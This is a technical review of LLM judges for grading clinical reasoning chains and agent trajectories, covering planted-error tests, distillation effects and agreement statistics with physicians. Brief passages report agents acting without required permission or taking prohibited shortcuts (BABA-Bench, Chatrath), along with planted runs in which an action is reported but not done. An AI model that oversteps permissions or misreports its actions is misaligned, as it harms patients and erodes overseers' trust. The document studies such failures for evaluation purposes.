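A single false alarm from the judge can trigger a cap and give a good answer a low score, so caps should apply only to a few precisely worded failures. "Does not tell her to stop ibuprofen" is a usable condition, whereas "gives unsafe advice" is too open to interpretation. A developer can also run the judge several times on these conditions and apply the cap only if most runs agree.

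A link can fail because the answer omits it or contradicts it, and CRC scores both as zero. The answer that skips the kidney result omits links, while the one that names diabetes as the cause replaces the right cause with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues would score completeness and correctness separately, so that good coverage in a long answer doesn't obscure its errors.

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on software specifications, suggests that judges can separate contradicted criteria from unsatisfied ones with little loss of consistency. On nearly 40,000 pairs of responses and criteria, nine judgements agreed with one another 94.1% of the time when the only choices were satisfied or not satisfied, and 92.3% of the time when contradicted was a third choice. Contradictions may be harder to recognise in medicine, where two causes can both be partly right.

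### Letting code reach the verdict

Once a judge has marked the individual items, ordinary code should calculate the totals and apply the thresholds. If the judge gives the overall verdict itself, that verdict may not match its marks. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by a judge's preferences. DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores for individual criteria explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts.

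Other judges are more consistent. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma studied four models that graded summaries, dialogues and essays. The models' scores for separate qualities accounted for 76% to 93% of the variation in their overall scores. But the qualities' order of importance implied by the models' scores had almost no relation to the order implied by human graders' scores. Agreement between the two orders ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

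The two studies used different judges and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, and both support computing the total in code rather than asking the judge for it. Code ensures that the verdict depends on the item marks, which a judge might ignore or weight strangely, and it uses weights that physicians have chosen and anyone can inspect.

*3DCodeVerse* (2026) is a working example that evaluates three-dimensional scenes that models write as code. Its judge records its observations before giving any scores. A program then averages the scores from repeated runs, takes majority votes on yes-or-no items and computes the total. To pass, a scene must reach the overall threshold, exceed a minimum on every criterion and satisfy all mandatory items. The program also stores each score cap with the evidence that triggered it, so a person can later see why a scene failed.

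The same division of work would suit clinical chains:

1. For each node, the judge quotes the relevant words from the answer and marks the node as present, missing or contradicted.
2. For each link, it does the same, with the cause and effect in front of it.
3. It answers separate yes-or-no questions about the conclusion and each safety item.
4. Code calculates NCR and CRC, applies any weights and caps, and gives the verdict.

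The judge doesn't need to give a CC score in this procedure, because coverage and links are already measured separately and physicians can decide in advance which links are core. Replacing broad ratings with yes-or-no questions may also make judges more consistent. Jiang and colleagues cite CheckEval (2025), in which this change raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45, although that figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

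If the judge credits the diabetes link by mistake, the program will include that error in the total. Another model can partly guard against this by checking whether each written explanation supports its mark. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tells the checking model to accept a negative mark only if the explanation identifies something missing, contradicted or insufficient, and not to object merely because it would have graded the answer differently.

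Once CC is removed, it matters whether the NCR threshold uses ≥ or >. An answer to the invented patient's question might state all three links correctly but say only that her kidneys "have got worse", without giving the value of 38. Its CRC is 100% and its NCR is exactly 0.75, so it passes with ≥ and fails with >. Physicians who consider the value essential can make it a mandatory item, and the verdict will then not depend on the sign.

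## What reasoning judges catch that answer-only grading misses

A chain judge costs more to run than an answer check and takes longer to set up, so it is only worth having if it finds errors the answer check would miss. A direct test is to plant a known error in a correct piece of work and see which graders detect it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) ran such a test on AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system.

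### Planting one error at a time

The tasks come from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 written by physicians, such as finding a laboratory result or ordering a drug. Ghafouri added 15 more on replacing potassium and magnesium. To complete a task, an agent requests data from the record, reads the responses, submits any orders and gives a final answer.

Two open-weight models attempted every task twice. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and used scripted runs where the models had produced nothing suitable. This gave 193 correct runs. Each of the 416 faulty runs is a copy of a correct run with one error added, such as a tenfold dose or another patient's record number.

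About three quarters of the errors Ghafouri introduces leave the final answer unchanged. For example, an agent should look up a patient's potassium level before ordering potassium. If Ghafouri deletes the lookup, the order and the closing message stay the same.

In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), six open-weight judges separately assessed faulty and correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk. The share of faulty runs flagged is not enough to score a judge, because a judge that flags every run would get 100%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, although 100 of them were correct.

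Mohammadi's remedy, which Ghafouri adopts, is paired discrimination, written Δ. It compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the correct run flagged) / (all pairs)

Suppose a judge assesses 100 pairs. It flags both runs in 50 pairs, only the faulty run in 20 and only the correct run in 10. It flags 70% of the faulty runs, but its Δ is (20 − 10) / 100, or 0.10, because most of its flags had nothing to do with the planted error. A perfect judge has a Δ of 1.

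This measure also shows why an answer-only judge cannot detect some errors. If an error leaves the final answer unchanged, the judge reads the same text for the flawed run and the correct one. It is therefore equally likely to flag either, so its expected Δ is zero, however capable the model. One of Mohammadi's judges, which read only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged 34% to 76% of such errors, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs just as often.

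### What the judges needed to see

When Ghafouri gave the judges only the task and the final answer and asked for an overall verdict, their Δ was −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged. They also flagged 56% of the correct runs. The table shows the results when the judges were instead asked to check each step.

| What the judge received | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
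|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's requests and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's stated reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges in the top row did no better on errors that changed the answer, because they had no answer key. A wrong potassium value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge without a key. Most answer-only grading uses a key, so the top row tests an unusually weak version of it.

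Adding the record's responses to the requests and orders raised Δ by 0.39 across all errors and by 0.64 for misreported clinical values. With the full run, overall Δ reached 0.75.

Adding the agent's stated reasoning brought no overall gain. It lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning repeats the wrong value and makes it seem well supported. A fluent account of the evidence is a poor substitute for showing a chain judge the evidence itself.

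Detection rates can be misleading. The 12 most dangerous errors, mostly wrong doses, all left the final answer unchanged, so judges given only that answer could not have been reacting to the errors. Yet when asked for an overall verdict, these judges missed 11% of them, close to the 8% missed by judges given the full run.

### Which errors each grader finds

Ghafouri also compared the judges with the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker. The grader checks answers against a reference and applies rules to the submitted orders, so it covers somewhat more than the final answer. The judges in this table received the full run.

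| Planted error | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
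| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because the orders and answers were still right. It caught every other error, so it did better overall than the judges. Where a benchmark has good reference answers, a process judge is worth adding to catch errors the answer key cannot reveal. It is a poor replacement for the key.

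The judges' 95% on skipped checks also somewhat overstates their performance. Their average Δ for this error was at most 0.74, so they must have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs too.

Judges did worst at catching misreported values, even when they had the true value. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing faulty runs. In nine, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. Asking the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each value, then computing the verdict in code, might catch such cases.

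MedGemma 27B, a medical model, did worse than Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size, and failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges flagged all nine.

Combining the rule-based checker with a majority of the judges raised detection to 97%, without using the benchmark's reference answers. The checker could not raise false alarms on the correct runs, because Ghafouri had selected ones that passed the checker's rules, so it may look better here than it would elsewhere.

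False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most runs are correct. If 1 run in 100 had an error, about a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be genuine. If 5 in 100 did, 63% would be.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors can test what a grader is able to find, but not how often such errors occur. Ghafouri ran the checker on the 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, and the checker flagged only nine (1.5%). In each of the nine, the agent had correctly decided against an order but had not retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. On short tasks like these, an answer-only grader misses few of the procedural errors that the checker can detect.

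In longer tasks, outcome grading can miss broken rules. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as patient advocates, which have to deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers to get someone the care a doctor has recommended. Of the 921 runs that achieved everything required, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule on the way, most often by acting without the necessary permission. Grading outcomes alone would have put Claude Opus 5 well ahead of Grok 4.6, with 82% of runs successful against 66%, but each model both achieved the outcomes and followed the rules in only 52.5% of its runs.

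No LLM judge contributed to these grades, because a program checks permissions and evidence as the agent acts.

Chatrath and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that investigate hospital records. When they counted a correct verdict only if the agent had taken no prohibited shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system, and the systems' ranking changed. For the worst affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut.

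### Better answers, worse reasoning

MedThink-Bench ranked models differently on accuracy than on reasoning. A single model can also become more accurate while its reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with distillation, a common way to improve a small model by training it on solutions written by a larger one.

The larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two worked solutions for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team trained Qwen3-8B on these solutions, then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B on 1,273 other questions. For each question, they took one solution from each model and split it into steps. A judge, Kimi-K2.6, received one step at a time, along with the question, the options and the correct answer, and marked the step as correct, wrong or uncertain.

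Training might have made the model sound more confident, and a judge could mistake a change of tone for a change in accuracy. The judge's prompt is therefore "style-blind", with instructions to ignore tone, hedging and apparent confidence and decide only whether the medical claim is wrong. With another judge, GLM-4-32B, the measured rise in wrong steps was 14.3 percentage points under an ordinary prompt and 7.7 under the style-blind prompt.

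| Measure | Before training | After training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by vote over 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
| Wrong steps, Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps where both versions answered correctly, Kimi-K2.6 | 22.1% | 37.5% | |
| Wrong steps, GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong steps, first clinical expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Wrong steps, second clinical expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

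Every grader found more errors after training, but they disagreed widely about how many. The 50.3% is one judge's estimate, and it counts a step as wrong if any claim in it is false. The rise is much better supported than the error rate itself. The two experts independently marked the same 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and each found a rise of about 13 points.

The row for questions that both versions answered correctly is the most worrying for anyone who relies on answer-only grading. Developers often build training data by keeping only solutions that end in the right answer. Here that filter would have kept solutions in which more than a third of the steps were marked wrong. In one example, both versions chose the correct option, but the trained model confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

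Jiang, Peng and colleagues also explain how accuracy could rise at the same time. For 123 of the 159 questions that the model newly answered correctly by vote, the right option had already been its second choice, so a modest shift in the votes was enough to change the answer. The model had learned to pick the right option more often and to write like an expert, without gaining all the knowledge that an expert's explanation needs.

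The effect was smaller in larger models. In Qwen3-32B, wrong steps rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Mistral-7B, which was much weaker to begin with, improved in both accuracy and reasoning. Wrong steps did not increase on a set of school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer.

These error rates don't describe medical AI in general. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports reasoning errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations across 17 models, and in 1.7% for the best models, which included Claude Opus 4.5. That study counted biases and process errors per evaluation, not false claims per step, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The unit matters because a fairly low error rate per step can leave errors in most solutions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, cites a rheumatoid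 arthritis study in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but about 68% of its written solutions contained a clinically incorrect step. If each solution had ten steps and errors were independent, an error rate of about 11% per step would produce that figure.

### Multiple choice and chains in MedMemoryBench

*MedMemoryBench* includes multiple-choice questions and multi-hop questions, and a judge grades the reasoning chains for the multi-hop ones. Wang and colleagues tested 13 systems, all using GPT-5.1 to write the answers. Without the added distracting sessions, the systems scored 57.8% to 73.9% on multiple choice and 11.5% to 31.9% on multi-hop chains. The table shows eight of the systems and also includes their scores on questions about a patient's latest status, which an LLM judge grades without a chain.

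| System | Multiple choice | Latest status | Multi-hop chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no memory program | 73.9% | 76.6% | 24.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 73.3% | 45.5% | 18.9% |
| A-Mem | 71.6% | 52.0% | 31.9% |
| MemRL | 70.1% | 55.0% | 12.0% |
| Letta | 67.0% | 68.5% | 19.2% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 53.5% | 21.4% |
| GraphRAG | 60.0% | 46.4% | 11.5% |
| ReMem | 57.8% | 56.0% | 15.5% |

The columns come from different questions, so the gap between them can't be read as the share of correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. The multi-hop questions may be harder. A multiple-choice question also lists the correct answer among its options, and its prompt forbids any explanation, so nobody can tell how the model reached its choice.

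The strict pass rule also widens the gap, since one missing node or link usually fails an answer. Human graders would accept some answers that the judge rejects, and a rough correction for these would raise the best chain score from 32% to about 44%, still below the lowest multiple-choice score. The system with the full history scored 76.6% on latest status, so using an LLM judge does not in itself force scores down.

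The contrast is therefore at most suggestive. A fair comparison would grade the same multi-hop answers twice, once on the conclusion alone and once on the whole chain. The difference would show how many correct conclusions came with an incomplete or incorrect chain.

### The case for checking only the answer

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes answer-only grading as simple, objective and comparable across models, but a weak proxy for sound reasoning. A program that compares option letters costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, whereas Ghafouri's judges repeated their earlier verdicts in 93.4% of cases when they graded the same runs again.

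A judge's behaviour can also change while its prompt stays the same. Mohammadi reran a judge on the same input after an update to the software that runs the model, and the share of errors the judge flagged shifted by up to 54 percentage points for one type of error. A developer comparing scores from before and after the update could easily have mistaken its effect for a change in the agent.

The choice of judge also affects scores. Wang and colleagues regraded six systems with four different judges. Mem0's overall score was 35.0% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 48.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which moved it from last place to fourth. Two of the six question types in this score don't use a judge, so the combined score on the other four must have shifted by more.

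Better judges cost more. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, replacing a small judge with a larger one raised the judging score from 75.7 to 80.9 but made judging about ten times as expensive.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises an objection of principle, questioning whether a model that can't tell if an answer is correct can reliably judge the reasoning behind it, since both require the same knowledge. The evidence partly supports this doubt. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), judges read a model's reasoning on exam questions, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Their ability to tell correct from incorrect reasoning ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge and the subject, on a measure where a value near 1 is almost perfect. The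 judges weren't given a reference chain, which would have made them less dependent on their own knowledge.

Answer-only scores can be useful even when the answer key is imperfect. *MedUPS* (2026) draws on published reports of uncommon cases and treats whatever each report recorded next as the correct answer. The researchers inspected every failure of one model. On questions about what to do next, none of the failures was a clinical error, and in about three quarters the model had chosen a defensible step that wasn't the one recorded next. They conclude that differences between models' scores are informative, but that the scores don't measure clinical safety.

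### Choosing between them

Answer-only grading is the better choice when users need only the answer and experts trust the answer key. For example, when a program extracts a filtration rate from a record, the value is either right or wrong, and nobody will read an explanation. Answer-only grading also suits frequent comparisons between versions of a model on thousands of questions, because it is stable and cheap to run and can reveal a sudden drop in performance. Unless the key is reliable, developers should look at changes in the score rather than its level.

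Chain grading is worthwhile when someone will use the reasoning, such as a doctor who may act on the explanation or a developer who may train another model on it. It is also better when a correct answer is easy to reach from general knowledge, as with the invented patient's metformin, or when the developer needs to know whether to improve the search, the use of evidence or the causal reasoning. For required actions, such as a laboratory check before an order, developers should use coded rules first and a judge for whatever the rules can't express.

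A benchmark can also report answer and reasoning scores separately. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests reasoning about images that contain text, ranks models only by their automatically scored answers. It uses the judge's reasoning score to diagnose problems and to find cases where reasoning and answer disagree. The judge never sees the final answer, so a correct answer can't raise the score of bad reasoning. A clinical benchmark could copy most of this design, but its judge would need to see the recommendation whenever the last step of the reasoning leads to it.

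## Agreement between LLM judges and physicians

An LLM judge's marks for a reasoning chain are useful only if physicians would mostly give the same marks. Researchers test this by having people and the judge grade the same answers separately. The results range from close agreement to little better than chance. Much of the variation comes from what the judge had to decide and which statistic the researchers reported.

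### Correcting for chance

Wang and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on 200 answers sampled at random from three memory systems. Sixty of these were answers to multi-hop questions. Human annotators marked each one correct or incorrect against the reference answer, and the judge gave the same mark 95% of the time. The published figures correspond to these counts:

| | Humans passed it | Humans failed it | Total |
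|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Judge failed it | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Total | 11 | 49 | 60 |

If the human marks are taken as correct, the judge's precision is 1.00 (the humans also passed all 8 items it passed) and its recall is 0.73 (it passed 8 of the 11 items the humans passed).

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers were bad. A program that failed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the humans on 49 out of 60, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

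κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

*pₒ* is the share of answers on which the graders agreed. *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random.

For the multi-hop answers, the judge passed 8 out of 60 and the humans passed 11 out of 60, so:

*pₑ* = (8/60 × 11/60) + (52/60 × 49/60) = 0.73

κ = (0.95 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.81

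The program that fails everything has a kappa of 0, the level expected by chance, so the judge did much better than guessing. On a widely used scale, values above 0.8 count as "almost perfect", but that label is a convention with no particular clinical meaning.

The bigger problem is the small number of good answers. The recall of 73% comes from only 11 answers, so its 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from 43% to 90%. The judge may therefore reject more than half of the chains that people would accept, or only a tenth of them. Even the observed precision of 100% is compatible with a true value as low as 68%. Kappa is just as unstable. It would have been 0.74 if the judge had rejected one of the eight answers it passed, and 0.88 if it had accepted one of the three it wrongly failed.

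Both statistics also depend on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose 30 of the 60 answers had been acceptable, and the judge had accepted 22 of them and none of the others. Its recall and precision would be the same as before, but raw agreement would drop to 87% and kappa to 0.73. Kappa alone therefore isn't enough to rank two judges tested on different sets of answers.

Raw agreement is still more misleading than kappa. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit by Norman and colleagues (2026) of 21 judge models and about half a million judgements, in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

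### What one verdict per answer can validate

The human graders gave each multi-hop answer a single mark and did not mark its nodes and links. The comparison therefore supports the judge's final verdicts, but it does not directly test the node coverage rate, causal relation correctness or chain completeness on which those verdicts are based.

The judge and the humans could give an answer the same grade for different reasons. For example, an answer might tell the invented patient that diabetes harmed her kidneys and leave out her filtration rate of 38. A human might fail it for naming the wrong cause, while the judge might overlook the wrong cause and fail it for the missing number. The table would count this as agreement. A developer who used the judge's causal scores to decide what to fix would be relying on scores nobody had checked.

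Wang and colleagues don't state the annotators' profession for this comparison, although physicians had checked the benchmark's content. They also don't report how often two annotators agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether a second annotator would have matched the first better than the judge did.

### Plausible advice without the patient's details

The judge did worst on inference questions, which ask for advice suited to the patient.

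| Question type | Answers | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of events | 50 | 86% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Latest status | 30 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Inference | 60 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Multi-hop | 60 | 95% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The inference figures correspond to 14 answers that both the humans and the judge passed, 34 that both failed, 10 that only the humans passed and 2 that only the judge passed. Wang and colleagues found that many of the disagreements involved answers that were clinically plausible but not explicitly tied to the patient's details, which the humans tended to accept and the judge tended to reject.

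For example, the invented patient might ask what to take for a sore knee, and a model might give the good but generic advice that paracetamol is safer for her than ibuprofen.

Whether the judge is right to reject this reply depends on the purpose of the test. *MedMemoryBench* measures memory, and a system that had lost the patient's whole history could have written the same sentence, so passing it would give the system credit for remembering when it may not have. A clinic that wants to know whether patients get sound advice has more reason to agree with the human graders. They passed 24 of the 60 inference answers and the judge passed 16, so the judge's figures are too low for that purpose.

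Systems that write short replies probably lose more marks to this strictness than systems that recite the record, so it could change the ranking as well as the scores. The sample of 60 answers from three systems is too small to measure the difference.

### Correlation with experts' scores

Some researchers report correlation instead of kappa, especially when the judge gives a score rather than a verdict. In MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge's step scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model wrote the rationales. Without the experts' reference steps, the correlation fell to 0.01 to 0.27. Older measures based on similarity of wording did little better, at −0.17 to 0.45.

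Correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose physicians score three answers 50, 70 and 90, and an LLM judge scores them 30, 50 and 70. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 60, the physicians pass two answers and the judge passes one.

MedThink-Bench's judge does not seem to have a large offset of this kind. The experts gave the weakest model, Med42-70B, an average of 45%, and the judge gave it 48%. For the strongest, MedGemma-27B, the averages were 76% and 77%. Averages can match even when the judge and the experts disagree about individual steps, and Jiang and colleagues call the result promising rather than settled. Since the judge marks each expert step as supported or unsupported, a kappa for those marks would test agreement more directly.

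### The same verdict for different reasons

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLM judges can detect when a chatbot's answer to a patient leaves out something important. The study tested three judges (Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) with several scoring methods, from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

The main statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer better than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on 540 answers about young adults' mental health and pregnancy, which clinicians had checked for omissions. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 on 1,281 answers from HealthBench. The first set is the more direct test of agreement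 with clinicians because GPT-4.1 had applied the clinicians' criteria to the HealthBench answers.

A judge this weak saves clinicians no work, because they would still have to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Some judges looked much better on other statistics. Adding worked examples and more detailed instructions to one prompt raised Llama's F1 on HealthBench from 0.42 to 0.75, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The judge called more answers incomplete, which raises F1 in a set where 77% of them are, but it was no better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. On the clinicians' set, GPT-5 Mini with a checklist caught every incomplete answer, but its precision was only 34%. Since 34% of the answers were incomplete, it was flagging nearly every answer.

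DeLucia and colleagues then compared the judge's and the clinician's reasons, which fully matched for only 24.6% of the answers that both called incomplete. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Judges and physicians may also have agreed for different reasons in *MedMemoryBench*, where the comparison used single verdicts.

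These judges had a harder task than a chain judge, because most of them had to grade answers without being told what a complete answer should contain. When the HealthBench judges received the clinicians' criteria, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude that result, because GPT-4.1 had produced the labels from the same criteria. The result shows that models apply a checklist much as other models do, but clinicians might apply it differently.

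### A judge that came close to physicians

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*. They evaluated an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery at two Mayo Clinic sites. Two physicians independently sorted 1,285 exchanges into four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

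The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the physicians' category 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. When the researchers reduced the categories to "correct" and "incorrect", kappa was 0.84.

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

These estimates are far more precise than those from 11 acceptable chains because they are based on 928 correct and 357 incorrect responses. The 95% interval for the four-category kappa is 0.82 to 0.88, although it may be a little too narrow because many exchanges came from the same patients.

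The judge had the advantage of a prompt that turned the physicians' own rules into a series of decisions, and of approved clinical guidance to check the response against. The team refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and left it unchanged for the real questions, so the result does not come from tuning the prompt to them.

The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself, which could explain some of the 35 cases in which the judge accepted an incorrect response. The judge also rejected 50 responses that the physicians had considered adequate, half of them for being incomplete or not specific enough.

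These exchanges rarely required reasoning through a chain of causes. Checking whether advice about fasting before an operation matches the hospital's guidance is closer to checking a single node in a causal chain than to working out why a patient's kidneys are failing. The kappa of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence about grading multi-hop reasoning.

### Why agreement varies so much

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found lower agreement on less structured tasks across its 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The ranges combine different statistics, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order is plausible because graders have more room to disagree when they have to decide what matters.

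Comparisons within one study are more convincing because the judges and answers stay the same while the criterion changes. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee graded 640 answers to questions about eye disease. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 judged the same answers, with Llama 3.3-70B as a tiebreaker. Kappa between the LLM judges' result and the senior ophthalmologist's grades was 0.79 for factual accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness.

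Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six open-weight LLM judges with clinical experts on German hospital documents. They measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, which is related to kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For summaries of nursing notes, every judge's agreement with the experts was above 0.9 on comprehensibility and organisation, but ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 on accuracy. Averaging over all the criteria would hide the lower agreement on accuracy, the criterion that matters most to a patient.

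Agreement also depended on the form of the question. When the judges chose the better of two discharge summaries, their overall coefficients were only 0.20 to 0.50.

Pakull and colleagues also report that judges differed most from experts on the items where the experts agreed with one another, which should be the clearest cases. However, their measure compares whole distributions of scores and penalises any deviation more heavily when the experts are unanimous. The judges' average error fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

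| Judge | What it decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Wang and colleagues) | Whether a multi-hop answer is correct | κ 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Wang and colleagues) | Whether personal advice is correct | κ 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Zhou and colleagues) | Which expert steps a rationale covers | Correlation 0.68–0.87 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B, GPT-5 Mini (DeLucia and colleagues) | Whether an answer omits something important | AUC 0.49–0.66 |
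| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Collaco and colleagues) | Whether a response about surgery is appropriate | κ 0.85 |
| Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, with Llama 3.3-70B (Bulla and colleagues) | Accuracy; completeness | κ 0.79; κ 0.44 |
| Six open-weight models (Pakull and colleagues) | Quality scores for clinical summaries | Gwet's coefficient 0.62–0.87 |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. A better model should make fewer medical mistakes and miss fewer facts in a long answer, but it won't necessarily agree with physicians more often when the disagreement is about standards. Even a very capable judge that follows Wang and colleagues' prompt would reject the advice about paracetamol, because the prompt requires it to.

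### How often physicians agree with each other

Agreement between physicians is a fairer baseline for the LLM judge's kappa of 0.56 than a perfect 1, because two physicians grading the same answers would not reach 1 either.

In Bulla and colleagues' study, the judges agreed with each physician on accuracy (kappa 0.79 and 0.75) more than the two physicians agreed with each other (0.66). On completeness, the physicians agreed more with each other (0.57) than with the judges (0.44 and 0.47). The judges' agreement with the physicians on accuracy may have been raised somewhat because the senior ophthalmologist had also prepared the reference answers in the judges' prompt.

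The scoping review gives two more comparisons. On HealthBench, agreement between models and physicians was 0.57 to 0.71 on a version of F1 that averages the scores for criteria met and not met, and agreement between physicians was 0.57 to 0.73. On MedHELM, a set of medical tasks, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.47 between a panel of LLM judges and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between graders.

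Some of the disagreement between experts comes from vague instructions, which people can rewrite, so the review is only partly right to conclude that this disagreement sets a ceiling on what judges can achieve. Medical educators have seen this with IDEA, a tool for grading the reasoning in doctors' notes. It covers the case summary, the possible diagnoses, the explanation of the reasoning and the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues report that the original 2015 studies found ICCs of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making, which was good enough for feedback to trainees but not for important decisions about them. A 2022 revision had an ICC of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.90.

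Different people graded different notes in the two sets of studies, so the new wording may not account for the whole improvement. The revised tool is at least practical on a large scale. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians at two institutions used it to rate 1,150 admission notes, scoring each note's differential diagnosis and explanation on separate three-level scales. The researchers then developed automated graders from these ratings. But neither version of IDEA was designed to check each causal link in a chain, so its reliability doesn't show how well physicians would agree on individual links.

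Experts may agree much less on reasons than on conclusions. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* describes a pilot study by Nir Horesh and colleagues, in which experts compared ChatGPT's recommendations for 15 cancer patients with those of a hospital's specialist team. Kappas between the experts were 0.33 to 0.58 on whether the recommendations matched, but only 0.05 to 0.09 on the justification. Fifteen patients are far too few for a reliable kappa. Still, developers of a benchmark that grades reasoning should check whether their own physicians agree on the links between steps before they treat a judge's disagreement with those physicians as the judge's error.

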